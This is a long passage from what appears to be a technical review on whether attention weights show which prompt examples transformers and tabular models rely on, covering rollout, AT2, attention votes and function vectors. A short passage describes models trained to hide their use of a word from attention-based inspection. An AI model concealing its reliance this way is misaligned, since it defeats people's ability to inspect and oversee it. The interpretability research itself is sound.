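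The low correlations between attention weights and removal effects are the strongest evidence here against using the weights to measure reliance. The alternative weights are weaker evidence because there may be no input that would produce them. The work on deception shows only that a low attention weight does not rule out reliance.

### What carries over to language models

The experiments covered small classifiers, most of them with one attention layer, so their results are weak evidence about a model with hundreds of heads. But transformers also have the problem of mixing, and it is worse in them because mixing happens at every layer.

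Shuffling the attention weights among the example recordings considerably changed the size of the error in Chronos-2, the forecasting model described earlier, so insensitivity to shuffling doesn't hold for every model. The correlation between attention weights and removal effects also varies by model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that in the earlier ContextCite experiments, average attention was accurate for some language models and very inaccurate for others. A chart of average attention may therefore be fairly good or nearly useless depending on the model, and the chart alone doesn't show which.

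Attention weights can fail to show what a language model uses even if its developer did not train it to hide this. Pruthi's models hid their use of a word in two ways, through neighbouring positions and through larger vectors. Any transformer can do both, and ordinary training does not discourage either.

### Why a large weight can go with a small effect

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an example made the answer more or less likely. When the label is a single token, the model computes its attention at the last position before it produces any label, so the weights are the same whichever label the analyst asks about. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", and would probably attend to words that support either one. Similarly, a strongly attended example may be the reason the model answered "bar",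 or the reason it wasn't more confident in "bar".

Attention weights also leave out the size of what a head collects. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed a correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They multiply the attention weight by the vector that it scales and take the length of the result:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the model's main vector. In the language model BERT, many heads gave large weights to separators and punctuation, but the value vectors at those positions were so short that they contributed little to the output.

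The corrected score still leaves out the direction of each example's contribution. Suppose a head gives two examples a weight of 0.5 each, and their vectors after multiplication by $W_O$ are 2 and −2 along the same line. Each example then gets a score of 1, but together they add zero to the model's vector. The score also doesn't show whether a contribution favours "bar", favours "foo", or has nothing to do with the label.

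Some positions collect attention whatever they contain. The most common is the start of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, observed this while measuring how attention falls with distance in ordinary text. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, their measurements reached the beginning of the text, and mean attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens. If a prompt begins with an example, with no instruction or start marker before it, a summed score counts all of this attention toward the first example.

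Outside the attention sink, nearer tokens receive much more attention. In the same measurements, mean attention in the three models compared was 79% to 90% lower at a distance of 50 tokens than at 5. Averaging each example's score over several orders of the examples helps correct for position, as it does with removals, but the average does not describe the single prompt that someone sent.

### Following attention through the layers

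Abnar and Zuidema, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tried to trace the mixed information in later layers back to its source with a method called attention rollout. They average the heads in each layer to get a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ of attention weights. Because each position also keeps its own earlier vector, they mix this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the layers together:

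$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(A^{(\ell)} + I\bigr)$$

The last row of $R$ gives each original position's share in the final vector.

Take a model with two layers and three positions: example A, example B and the final arrow. In the first layer, B gives A a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1, while the arrow gives A and B 0.1 each and itself 0.8. In the second layer, the arrow gives A 0.1, B 0.8 and itself 0.1. Going by the second layer alone, B has eight times the weight of A. Rollout gives A a share of

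$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.2575$$

and B a share of 0.2475. A is now slightly ahead, because 45% of what the arrow collected from B in the second layer had come from A in the first, and this adds to what the arrow collected from A directly.

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with removal effects and gradients better than raw attention did. But rollout still has several of the faults of raw weights, since it averages the heads, leaves out the value vectors and has no negative scores. It also assumes that every position keeps half of its old vector at every layer.

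In left-to-right models, rollout is also biased towards the start of the prompt. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there through all the earlier layers. Suppose every later position gives the first one 5% of its attention, and so passes it 2.5% of its share at each layer after the mixing with $I$. Over 36 layers, the first position ends up with $1 - 0.975^{36}$, or about 60%, of the total. Real sinks often receive far more than 5% of the attention. Rollout on a long prompt is therefore likely to produce high scores near the beginning, whatever the examples contain.

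### Attention over examples in recent models

Liu and colleagues measured attention over prompt examples directly. Their examples were rows of random numbers with a target computed from a simple linear formula, so no row was more important than another by design. When they gave Llama-3-8B-instruct ten rows, its attention followed a U-shaped pattern, higher on the first and last rows than on the middle ones. The pattern was the same with 20 different rows. It also appeared within each row, where the first and last variables received more attention. When they shuffled the variables, whichever ones landed at the ends received the extra attention.

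Liu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why predictions change with the order of the examples. Reversing ten examples changed Llama's average error by 9.7%. The same reversal changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by 69%, or by 44% when the prompt stated that the examples were in no particular order. TabPFN is built to treat rows alike, and its error changed by less than 1%.

The link between attention and order is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't change the attention itself. There is also some reason to doubt that both ends of the U reflect influence. In four-example prompts, Nguyen and Wong found that the example nearest the query had more influence than the first, though they used other models and tasks, so the comparison is loose. The extra attention at the start could be partly an attention-sink effect. Removing the first, middle and last rows in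 turn would show whether their effects also form a U.

Attention responds to what the examples contain as well as where they are. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* found that attention correlated with the scores printed beside the examples, with each model's average correlation between 0.29 and 0.43. The examples were sorted by ascending score, so the highest scores were nearest the end, where attention tends to be higher anyway. Position is probably not the main explanation, though, because the correlation on a reading task was 0.45 with the scores printed as decimals and 0.04 with no scores printed.

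The models' average correlations are modest. Squaring them suggests that the printed ratings account for roughly 8% to 18% of the variation in the attention ranks. Even a perfect correlation would only show that attention followed the ratings. Nobody had measured each example's effect on the output by removing it, so the figures can't show how well attention tracks reliance.

The average also mixes a few heads that follow the printed scores with many that mostly follow something else. In each model, fewer than one head in twenty had raw attention scores that closely followed the printed scores. The paper reports a regression that predicts attention from the printed score, the example's position and its similarity to the query. In the specialized heads, the coefficient for the printed score was on average 79% to 89% as large as the largest of the three coefficients, compared with only 27%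 to 35% over all heads.

### Changing attention and checking the output

The same paper scaled the output of the specialized heads up and down. It measured behaviour by how strongly the printed scores correlated with changes in the probability of each example's text. Multiplying their output by 1.5 strengthened this correlation by 15% to 23%, and halving the output weakened it by 31% to 42%. Scaling the output of randomly chosen heads changed the correlation by 4% at most, so the specialized heads evidently matter for the behaviour. But scaling a head's output scales what it collected from every example by the same factor, so the test doesn't show that the head's weights rank the examples correctly.

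Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights directly by adding a fixed amount to the raw attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in every head and layer, before the softmax. The largest amount was 2, which multiplies a token's term in the softmax by about 7.4. Mean attention to those tokens rose by only 16% to 24%, because the weights must still add up to 1 and so many tokens got the same boost. The change had no reliable effect on performance in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances were offset by losses at longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

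Dangal and Shakya conclude that mean attention mostly describes a computation without controlling it, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while several of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90. They also boosted a large class of words everywhere at once, which is very different from moving attention from one prompt example to another.

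In a separate test, they gave models four facts about invented names and counted how often the right name ranked above the other three. They argue that a faster fall in attention doesn't predict worse retrieval, but in their main comparison, the model whose attention fell faster did retrieve worse. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and their success rates were 58.5% and 84%, respectively. The results within each model support their view better. Both models retrieved the right name more often at 80 tokens than at 10, where attention was much higher, although the spacing between the facts had also changed.

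Chronos-2 is the clearest case in which moving attention between examples changed the output. The effect of attention on an answer seems to depend heavily on the model and on which weights change, so an analyst has to test a model before making a claim about it.

### AT2: learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry built such a test into the score itself. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), keeps the attention weights from each head separate and uses removals to learn how much each head should count. It divides the input into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or whole prompt examples, and works as follows:

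1. Collect a training set of prompts with the model's own responses. The main experiments used 2,000.
2. For each prompt, choose 32 random subsets of the sources, each keeping or hiding every source with equal probability. Hide the sources with an attention mask and record the log-odds of the original response.
3. From the run with nothing hidden, compute the attention that each head gives to each source. Sum over the tokens of the source and average over the tokens of the response.
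4. Give each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and score source $i$ as $w_i = \sum_h \theta_h a_{ih}$, where $a_{ih}$ is the attention from step 3.
5. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the sources left in a prompt correlate as closely as possible with the recorded log-odds.
6. For a new prompt, apply the same coefficients to the attention from a single run.

The coefficients start out equal, so training begins from the plain average and departs from it only where the removal results support a change.

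The two heads from the table above illustrate the fitting. Suppose removing A, B or C lowers the log-odds of the answer by 1.2, 0.6 or 0.2 respectively, and that these effects add when several examples are removed. With equal coefficients, the summed scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the log-odds over all eight subsets, even though the average ranks B above A. Training would discard head 2 by setting its coefficient to zero, because the scores are then proportional to the real effects and the correlation is exactly 1.

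ContextCite fits new source scores for every prompt, while AT2 fits its head coefficients once and reuses them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with documents, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose sources included its own written reasoning. They measured the linear datamodeling score and the drop in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources.

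AT2 consistently beat average attention on these measures, and roughly matched ContextCite when ContextCite used a substantial number of removals per prompt. The paper plots the margins but doesn't give them as numbers. It describes average attention as performing quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still did well. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

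No simple rule would have picked the same heads in advance. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread much more evenly in the other two models. A rule such as "use the last layer" or "use the later half" may therefore work for one model and fail on another.

AT2's success shows that attention weights contain information about removal effects, but the method needed 64,000 runs with sources removed to identify which heads had that information. A plain average of the same weights did worse. These results support using attention weights that have been calibrated against removals on the model in question, but not a raw average whose accuracy nobody has checked.

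### What calibration leaves unsolved

AT2's training objective is a correlation, which stays the same if every score doubles. The scores therefore have no units, and a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that removing the example lowers the log-odds by 0.4. The scores can support a claim about which examples matter more, but to find the size of an effect, the analyst has to remove the example and measure the change in log-odds.

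Cohen-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attention weights don't capture how the effect of one source depends on another. If either of two examples is enough for the answer, both may have high AT2 scores, even though removing only one wouldn't change the answer.

Labels may cause more trouble for prompt examples than either of these. In the weighted vote, the direction of a removal effect depends on the example's label, but AT2 gives each head one fixed coefficient regardless of the label. If a head attends equally to a similar "bar" example and a similar "foo" example, it adds the same amount to both examples' scores, whichever label the model chose. Some heads may attend mainly to examples whose labels match the coming answer, and AT2 could learn to use them. Its published tests used sentences and tokens from documents and reasoning, where opposing labels don't arise in this way.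 A simple remedy might be to fit separate coefficients for examples whose labels match the answer and those whose labels don't.

Cheng and colleagues studied a setting closer to a label prompt, because their models choose among fixed answers without writing any text. However, their prompts contained passages, not worked examples. They trained AT2 on 44,747 questions and checked how often its top-ranked passage was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. The first row of this table shows the result when AT2 used every head in every layer, as in the original method. The second row shows the result when it used only the layers that can attend to the whole prompt.

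| Heads used | Jeff-1.1-Large | Jeff-1.1-Medium | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 38.2% | 43.3% | 27.7% | 34.8% |
| Heads that can attend to the whole prompt | 54.9% | 64.4% | 41.5% | 57.1% |

The first two models are versions of the other two, fine-tuned to make decisions. The gains of 14 to 22 percentage points suggest that fitting the coefficients doesn't fully make up for a poor choice of layers.

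Their own method, Jevidence, makes two main changes to AT2. It learns from removing one passage at a time instead of random subsets, and it adds the average attention from a few positions just before the last one. The extra positions gave the largest improvement over AT2. This is a reason for someone scoring examples in a label prompt to look at attention from the query tokens and the separators before the final arrow, as well as from the arrow itself.

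Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, however, and Cheng and colleagues say they are interested in evidence for the right answer, not in what influenced the model. Jevidence matched the annotators better than the removal effects it had learned from, even on questions the model got wrong. Cheng and colleagues also asked models whether a proposed answer to a financial question was correct, then replaced that answer with a wrong number or the letter "x". After the change, the passages Jevidence ranked first matched the annotators about as often as before, while those ranked first by removal matched them much less often.

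That stability is useful for finding evidence, but it is a reason to doubt a measure of reliance. When the question changes, the model may give a different answer for a different reason, and a faithful score should be able to change too.

Calibration also requires many runs. Training AT2 took 64,000, enough to remove each example in turn from 6,400 prompts with ten examples each. For fewer prompts than that, direct removal is the better choice because it measures the effect itself. AT2 becomes attractive when prompts hold hundreds of examples or a system needs scores for every answer. Even then, the analyst should remove examples of both labels from a sample of real prompts and compare the effects with the scores.

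## Finding the layers and heads that carry the prediction

The best evidence on how to interpret attention weights comes from studies that first find which part of a network a prediction depends on, then change the attention there and check the output. Averaging over every layer and head mixes the weights that matter with many that don't. The weights at one well-chosen layer can track a model's predictions closely, though they may still be misleading about individual examples.

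### A vote at one layer of TabPFNv2

Biloš and colleagues studied TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification datasets. To find where each model forms its prediction, they fitted a simple classifier to the vectors after each layer and measured how well it predicted the labels. In TabPFNv2, which has twelve layers numbered from 0, the classifier's average accuracy rose from 0.47 after layer 8 to 0.78 after layer 9. Attention between rows was also most concentrated at layer 9 on every dataset. The average entropy of that attention was about the same as if it were spread evenly over six rows, compared with 23 rows at layer 0.

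They then used the attention at layer 9 for a weighted vote over the labels, averaged over the layer's six heads:

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6}\ \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \alpha_i^{(h)}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to labelled row $i$ when the model processes the query, and $\hat{p}(c)$ is the vote's probability for label $c$. These probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. The average correlation was higher with two labels (0.93) than with ten (0.80).

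To test whether the model needs this attention pattern, Biloš and colleagues gave every labelled row the same weight at layer 9 and changed nothing else. Average accuracy on ten classification datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.49, which is roughly what we would expect if the model predicts by a weighted vote. With equal weights, a vote always picks the most common label, which gives an average accuracy of 0.50 across the 49 datasets.

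The correlation would have been much weaker evidence without the comparison to votes with shuffled rows. On one customer dataset, where 88% of the rows have the same label, the vote's correlation with the model was 0.98, but this was only 1.46 standard deviations above the average for shuffled votes. Across all the datasets, the correlation was on average 6.8 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

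The regression version of TabPFNv2, which predicts numbers, shows why the intervention matters. On the nine datasets where the model learned anything, a layer-9 vote over the known values correlated with its predictions at 0.80 to 0.97. Yet making the weights equal at that layer lowered the average $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explain, only from 0.79 to 0.59. A pure vote with equal weights would predict the same number for every query, so its $R^2$ would be about zero.

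Biloš and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the regression model's attention, which was already spread over more rows. That probably explains part of it, but a model that still distinguishes between queries when all the layer 9 weights are equal must have another route from the labelled rows to the answer. A vote can therefore match a model's output very well without being the only way the model produces it.

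### Totals for each label and weights for single rows

The vote adds up the attention weights by label, so its correlation with the model tests only those totals, not the weights of individual rows. Suppose two rows labelled "bar" have weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Swapping the weights or giving both rows 0.3 leaves the vote unchanged. All three sets of weights match the model equally well, but each would produce a different chart.

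Making all the weights equal doesn't settle this either, because it moves weight between labels as well as within them. A sharper test would shuffle the weights only among rows with the same label. If the model computes a vote, its answer shouldn't change. This test can't show which row's weight is right, though. The analyst has to change the rows one at a time to find that out.

An individual head's vote can also differ from the average. Biloš and colleagues computed a separate vote for each of the six heads on ten datasets. The table gives the correlation between each head's vote and the model's predictions for three of the datasets.

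| Dataset | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (credit-g) | 0.95 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.98 | −0.40 | 0.97 |
| Liver disease (ilpd) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.81 |

A negative correlation means the head tends to put more weight on a label when the model gives that label a lower probability. An analyst who chose head 4 because it worked on the credit data would get a misleading chart on the other two datasets. No single head was essential, since disabling any one of them at layer 9 lowered accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points.

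A list of the rows most similar to the query would be a poor substitute for the weights, even in a model that behaves like a similarity-weighted vote. Distances between the original rows explained on average 22% of the variation in layer-9 attention, while distances between the model's own vectors at layer 8 explained 48%.

### The same vote fails in TabICLv2

TabICLv2 is slightly more accurate than TabPFNv2, but an attention vote doesn't reproduce its predictions. Biloš and colleagues applied several simple rules to each model's internal vectors or attention weights and measured how accurate the results were.

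| Model | Model's own accuracy | Attention vote | Five nearest rows | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 |

The vote for TabICLv2 used the layer with the most concentrated attention on each dataset. Instead choosing the layer that gave the best accuracy raised the vote's accuracy from 0.470 to 0.601, still far below the model's own.

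The rule in the last column averages the final-layer vectors of all the labelled rows in a class and assigns the query to the class with the nearest average:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_c \lVert h_q - \mu_c \rVert$$

Here $h_i$ is the final vector of row $i$, $h_q$ is the query's final vector, and $n_c$ is the number of rows in class $c$. This rule has no fitted parameters, and its accuracy is within 1.1 points of TabICLv2's.

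In a comparison with class averages, every row in a class has the same weight, $1/n_c$, whatever the query is. If the other vectors stayed fixed, removing row $j$ would move the average of its class by

$$\frac{\mu_c - h_j}{n_c - 1}$$

If a model averages the rows in each class, the unusual rows would matter most because they pull the average furthest, whereas in a similarity-weighted vote the rows closest to the query matter most. A chart of row weights would therefore have to be read differently for the two models, even though their accuracy is nearly the same.

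A vote among the five nearest rows in the final layer was just as accurate as the class-average rule, and it agreed with TabICLv2 on about 94% of queries. The evidence therefore doesn't favor class averages over nearest neighbors. By the final layer, rows of the same class are so close together that the two rules usually give the same answer, though they could still differ in which individual rows matter.

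TabICLv2's accuracy depends heavily on attention, but not on any single layer of it. Making attention equal in the first of its twelve main layers lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and in the last by 0.2 points. Making it equal in all twelve lowered accuracy from 0.862 to 0.572. Testing one layer at a time could lead an analyst to conclude, wrongly, that attention hardly matters in this model.

### Flipping the labels of central rows

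If TabPFNv2 relies on a vote, changing the labels of heavily weighted rows should make its predictions much worse. Biloš and colleagues describe one of their attacks as flipping the labels of the rows that receive the most attention. But the procedure they give in detail flipped the labels of the 15% of rows that were closest to all the other rows, without using the attention weights for a particular query.

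On 24 datasets, the attack lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 3.7 points, TabICLv2's by 3.3 and Mitra's by 2.8. A small neural network trained from scratch on the same altered data lost 2.8 points. XGBoost, which builds decision trees and has no attention, lost 4.8.

Biloš and colleagues take the gap between the foundation models and the small network as support for their account. I think the gap is weak evidence for an attention vote. TabICLv2 doesn't work by such a vote but lost almost as much as TabPFNv2, and XGBoost lost more than either. Central rows probably matter to most methods that learn from labelled data.

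A more specific attack would pick different rows for each query. It would flip the labels of the five rows with the largest layer-9 weights, then flip five rows with the same labels but small weights, and compare the damage. If the model predicts by a weighted vote, the first set should do much more damage. The weights should also give the size of each effect, because relabelling a row would move the vote by exactly that row's weight.

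### Why the vote describes behaviour

Biloš and colleagues propose simple rules that reproduce what a model outputs for a given input, and that later experiments could prove wrong. They write that these rules are "not claims about internal computation". The distinction is easy to forget, and elsewhere in the same work they write about what each model "actually computes".

Attention at layer 9 was necessary for TabPFNv2's accuracy but not sufficient. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, and disabling the MLP in any one layer lowered accuracy to about 0.42. The layers after the vote also seem to correct it, especially when there are many labels. The layers before layer 9 have already mixed information between the rows.

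The vote is also less accurate than the model. Biloš and colleagues called a rule faithful only if its accuracy was within 3 points of the model's and it met other conditions. TabPFNv2's vote met all the conditions on 40 of the 49 datasets, but its average gap was 5.0 points. They describe Mitra's vote as falling short because its average gap was 4.5 points, and by that standard TabPFNv2's vote also falls short on average.

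Concentrated attention is also not enough to show that a head matters. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied attention between columns, not between rows, in the regression model TabPFN-2.5 on two synthetic tasks. At the first layer, two of the three heads had almost equally concentrated attention. On a task where the target was $ab + c$, disabling one of these heads changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any other head at any layer. Disabling the other had almost no effect.

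The most important layer can also differ between tasks. For the head that mattered most, Gupta and colleagues found the largest effect at layer 0 on the first task and at layer 16 on the second, which had 50 input columns. Two synthetic tasks are too few to show what causes the difference, but they do show that a layer chosen on one task may not be right for another.

### Function vectors in language models

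A vote over labels can work only if the answer is one of the labels in the prompt. Suppose the examples pair countries with their capitals, such as China with Beijing, and the query is Peru. The right answer, Lima, doesn't appear in the prompt. The examples indicate which task to do, and the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

Earlier work found that some attention heads, called function-vector heads, carry the task in an extractable form. The sum of their outputs at the final position is a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state often makes the model do the task, even on a prompt with no examples.

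Wang and colleagues located these heads in six language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task and average each head's output at the final position.
2. Shuffle the labels in the prompts, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer.
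4. Average this change over many prompts and keep the heads with the largest values.

If $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, $y^*$ the right answer and $\bar{a}_h$ the average output of head $h$, then step 3 measures

$$P(y^* \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y^* \mid \tilde{p})$$

In Gemma-2-2B, the model they studied most closely, they kept 20 of the 208 heads. This procedure is a better way to choose heads than looking at how concentrated their attention is, because it measures a head's effect on the answer. However, it replaces the head's whole output, so it doesn't show which examples in a prompt contributed to that output.

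### Adding up one vector per example

Most earlier studies averaged function vectors over many prompts. Wang and colleagues extracted one from each prompt and asked how it depends on the separate examples. They blocked the final position from attending to anything except example $i$ and the query, and added up the outputs of the function-vector heads to get a vector $v_i$. They repeated this for every example and fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

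$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The fitted vectors closely matched the real function vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, their mean cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was at least 0.925 for every task and setting shown in the main results, and the mean $R^2$ was at least 0.875. When Wang and colleagues added the fitted vectors to prompts with no examples, they got most of the accuracy that the real ones produced.

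The fit works very well even though it uses one set of weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ for every prompt in a batch. A head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but this doesn't guarantee that a fixed set will work, because the attention weights normally depend on the whole prompt.

This is also why the fitted weights can't explain a single prompt. Suppose China and Beijing are the second example in one prompt, and Kenya and Nairobi are the second in another. Both pairs get the weight $w_2$, which describes how much the second position contributes on average over the batch. They would get the same weight even if one pair were especially helpful in its prompt.

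The table shows the normalized fitted weights for prompts with five examples. Each row adds up to slightly more than 1. In the rows marked "separate", Wang and colleagues blocked attention between examples, so the model processed each one independently. In the present-to-past task, only examples 2 and 4 clearly showed what the task was.

| Task | Processing | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
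| Country to capital | Separate | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital | Normal | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Present to past tense | Separate | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Present to past tense | Normal | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The vectors $v_i$ for one task resemble each other, so a regression can lower one vector's weight and raise another's with little change in the fit. The fifth example's weight of −0.01 therefore doesn't mean that the example did harm.

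Wang and colleagues measured this resemblance indirectly by trying to rebuild each function vector from the example vectors of a different prompt for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and the $R^2$ was often 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the close fit therefore comes from what prompts for the same task share, rather than from their particular examples. The fit was also looser in a small test with 20 examples, where the $R^2$ was 0.69 for the capitals task in Gemma-2-9B.

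An analyst who wants scores for one prompt can skip the regression. In the notation used for a single head, the part of the function vector that comes directly from example $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_{h \in \text{FV}} \ \sum_{s \in E_i} \alpha_s^{(h)}\, v_s^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

The first sum is over the function-vector heads, and the second is over the tokens of the example. The vectors for all the examples, plus the parts from the query and the separators, add up exactly to the function vector of that prompt. Unlike the attention weights, these vectors include the sizes and directions of the values. They are still candidates for a score until someone checks them against the effect of changing the prompt.

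### Which examples the function-vector heads attend to

In ordinary prompts, the attention of these heads depends mostly on position. When the model processed the examples separately, later examples got more weight, which Wang and colleagues call recency bias. Normal processing evened out the weights as prompts got longer. In the capitals task with ten examples, it moved the average position of the attention from 5.98 to 5.44, where 5.5 would be perfectly even. A chart of these weights would be nearly flat, so it would not show that the model relied on one example more than another.

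The pattern changed when some examples were more informative than others. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the examples fit more than one task. In the present-to-past task, "let" paired with "let" fits both giving the past tense and copying the word, while "make" paired with "made" rules out copying.

Each prompt had ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When the model processed the examples separately, the three unambiguous ones got 32% of the attention on examples, about their share of the prompt. Under normal processing they got 61%, or about 20% each, compared with less than 6% for each ambiguous example. These figures are averages over 100 prompts for one task in Gemma-2-2B.

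To find out why the heads prefer unambiguous examples, Wang and colleagues swapped keys, the vectors a head compares with its query to set attention weights. They kept the query at the final position fixed and gave the ambiguous examples keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mainly on position. The reverse swap, which gave the unambiguous examples keys from ambiguous ones, had a similar effect. In both swaps, the model processed each example separately, so each key contains some sign of how informative its example is.

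The source of the query vector is more surprising, because in the kernel view a head attends to the examples whose inputs are most similar to the new input. Wang and colleagues computed the final position's query vector from prompts after replacing either the examples or the new input. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the new input mainly reduced the total attention on the examples. Replacing the examples with ones from an unrelated task moved attention from the unambiguous examples to the ambiguous ones.

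The choice among examples therefore depended largely on the other examples rather than on similarity to the new input. The exception was capitalization, where the new input mattered more. For the other ambiguous tasks, a score based on similarity to the new input would probably highlight the wrong examples.

### Separating routing from content

Letting examples exchange information can improve the function vector by changing where the final position attends, which depends on the keys and the query vector, or what it collects from each example, which depends on the values. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by taking the keys and query vector from one run and the values from another.

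They compared runs with separate and normal processing in all four combinations. Let $F(1,0)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector when the routing comes from the normal run and the values come from the separate one, and define the other three in the same way. The credit for routing is the average of its effects with each set of values:

$$\phi_{\text{routing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\bigr]$$

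This is a Shapley value with two players. Six models, five ambiguous tasks, three prompt lengths and two arrangements of the examples gave 180 combinations. Routing improved accuracy by at least 0.05 in 146 of them, and contextual values did so in 56. Contextual values sometimes made the function vector worse. On ordinary tasks, neither made a difference of at least 0.05 in 48 of 90 combinations.

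This is direct evidence that attention weights in language models can affect how well the function vector conveys the task, which goes further than the earlier finding that the heads favour informative examples. But the accuracy here is measured when Wang and colleagues add the function vector to prompts with no examples, at whichever layer and strength works best, rather than on the original prompts.

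The experiment also changed the routing to all the examples together, so the 61% share for the unambiguous examples doesn't mean that 61% of the answer's probability came from them, or that the model would fail if one of them were removed. The prompt contained three such examples, and either of the remaining two might have been enough.

All the tasks had short answers, such as a capital or a verb form. Wang and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on the function-vector approach and on how they located the heads, and that longer reasoning remains to be studied.

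### Information from earlier examples

A weight on an example's position isn't necessarily a weight on its text. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested which connections between positions Gemma-2 2B needs to learn a task from its prompt. They used five tasks: copying, capitalization, past tenses, capitals, and matching athletes with their sports.

To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads from A with those from a prompt of random words that had the same length and separators. They did this in every layer and head, while other positions continued to read A's original keys and values. Because the separators stayed the same, the test removed information about the task but kept the format.

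Bakalova and colleagues first kept only three kinds of connection: from each example's input to its label, from the examples' labels to the final position, and from the new input to the final position. No example could then affect another. The model kept at least 85% of its full accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalization and capitals.

They then restored connections between examples, from inputs to later inputs and from labels to later labels, choosing whichever were needed for each task. With ten examples, this recovered at least 90% of full accuracy on all five tasks. Connections between neighbouring examples were usually enough. The same connections also recovered at least 90% in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model.

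Information moved between examples mostly in the lower half of the network, and the results reached the final position mainly in the middle and upper layers. Most of the function-vector heads belonged to this second stage. When they attend to the label of example seven, for instance, the vector there may already contain information from example six.

This affects how to interpret the per-example vectors of Wang and colleagues. Under normal processing, they restricted what the final position could attend to, but later examples could still attend to earlier ones. The vector for the fifth example therefore includes any information its tokens had taken from the first four. The vectors from separate processing don't have this problem, but the model works differently when examples are processed separately, and it performs much worse on some tasks.

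One can measure an example's indirect influence by comparing the effects of two attention masks. The first blocks attention to the example from the final position only, and the second blocks it from every later position. If the second mask has a much larger effect, much of the example's influence passes through later examples, and the attention weight from the final position understates that influence.

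Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the final position uses from the examples' labels. They replaced the keys and values it read at the labels with those from other valid examples of the same task, and accuracy held up. When the replacements came from pairs that didn't fit the task, accuracy mostly collapsed. The final position evidently depended on the relation between input and label rather than the particular words.

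Replacing the China-Beijing pair with another correct pair may therefore change nothing, even if giving China the wrong capital makes the model more likely to fail.

### Testing the weights in one's own model

These studies suggest a four-step procedure for using attention weights as example weights. The first two steps use different queries from the last two, so that a layer or head can't look good simply because it was the best of many on the same data.

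1. **Locate the component.** Disable heads or make their attention equal, one layer at a time and then in groups, and measure the change in the answer's probability. Keep the heads or layers with large effects.
2. **Turn the weights into a prediction.** State which change to which example should affect the answer, in which direction and by how much.
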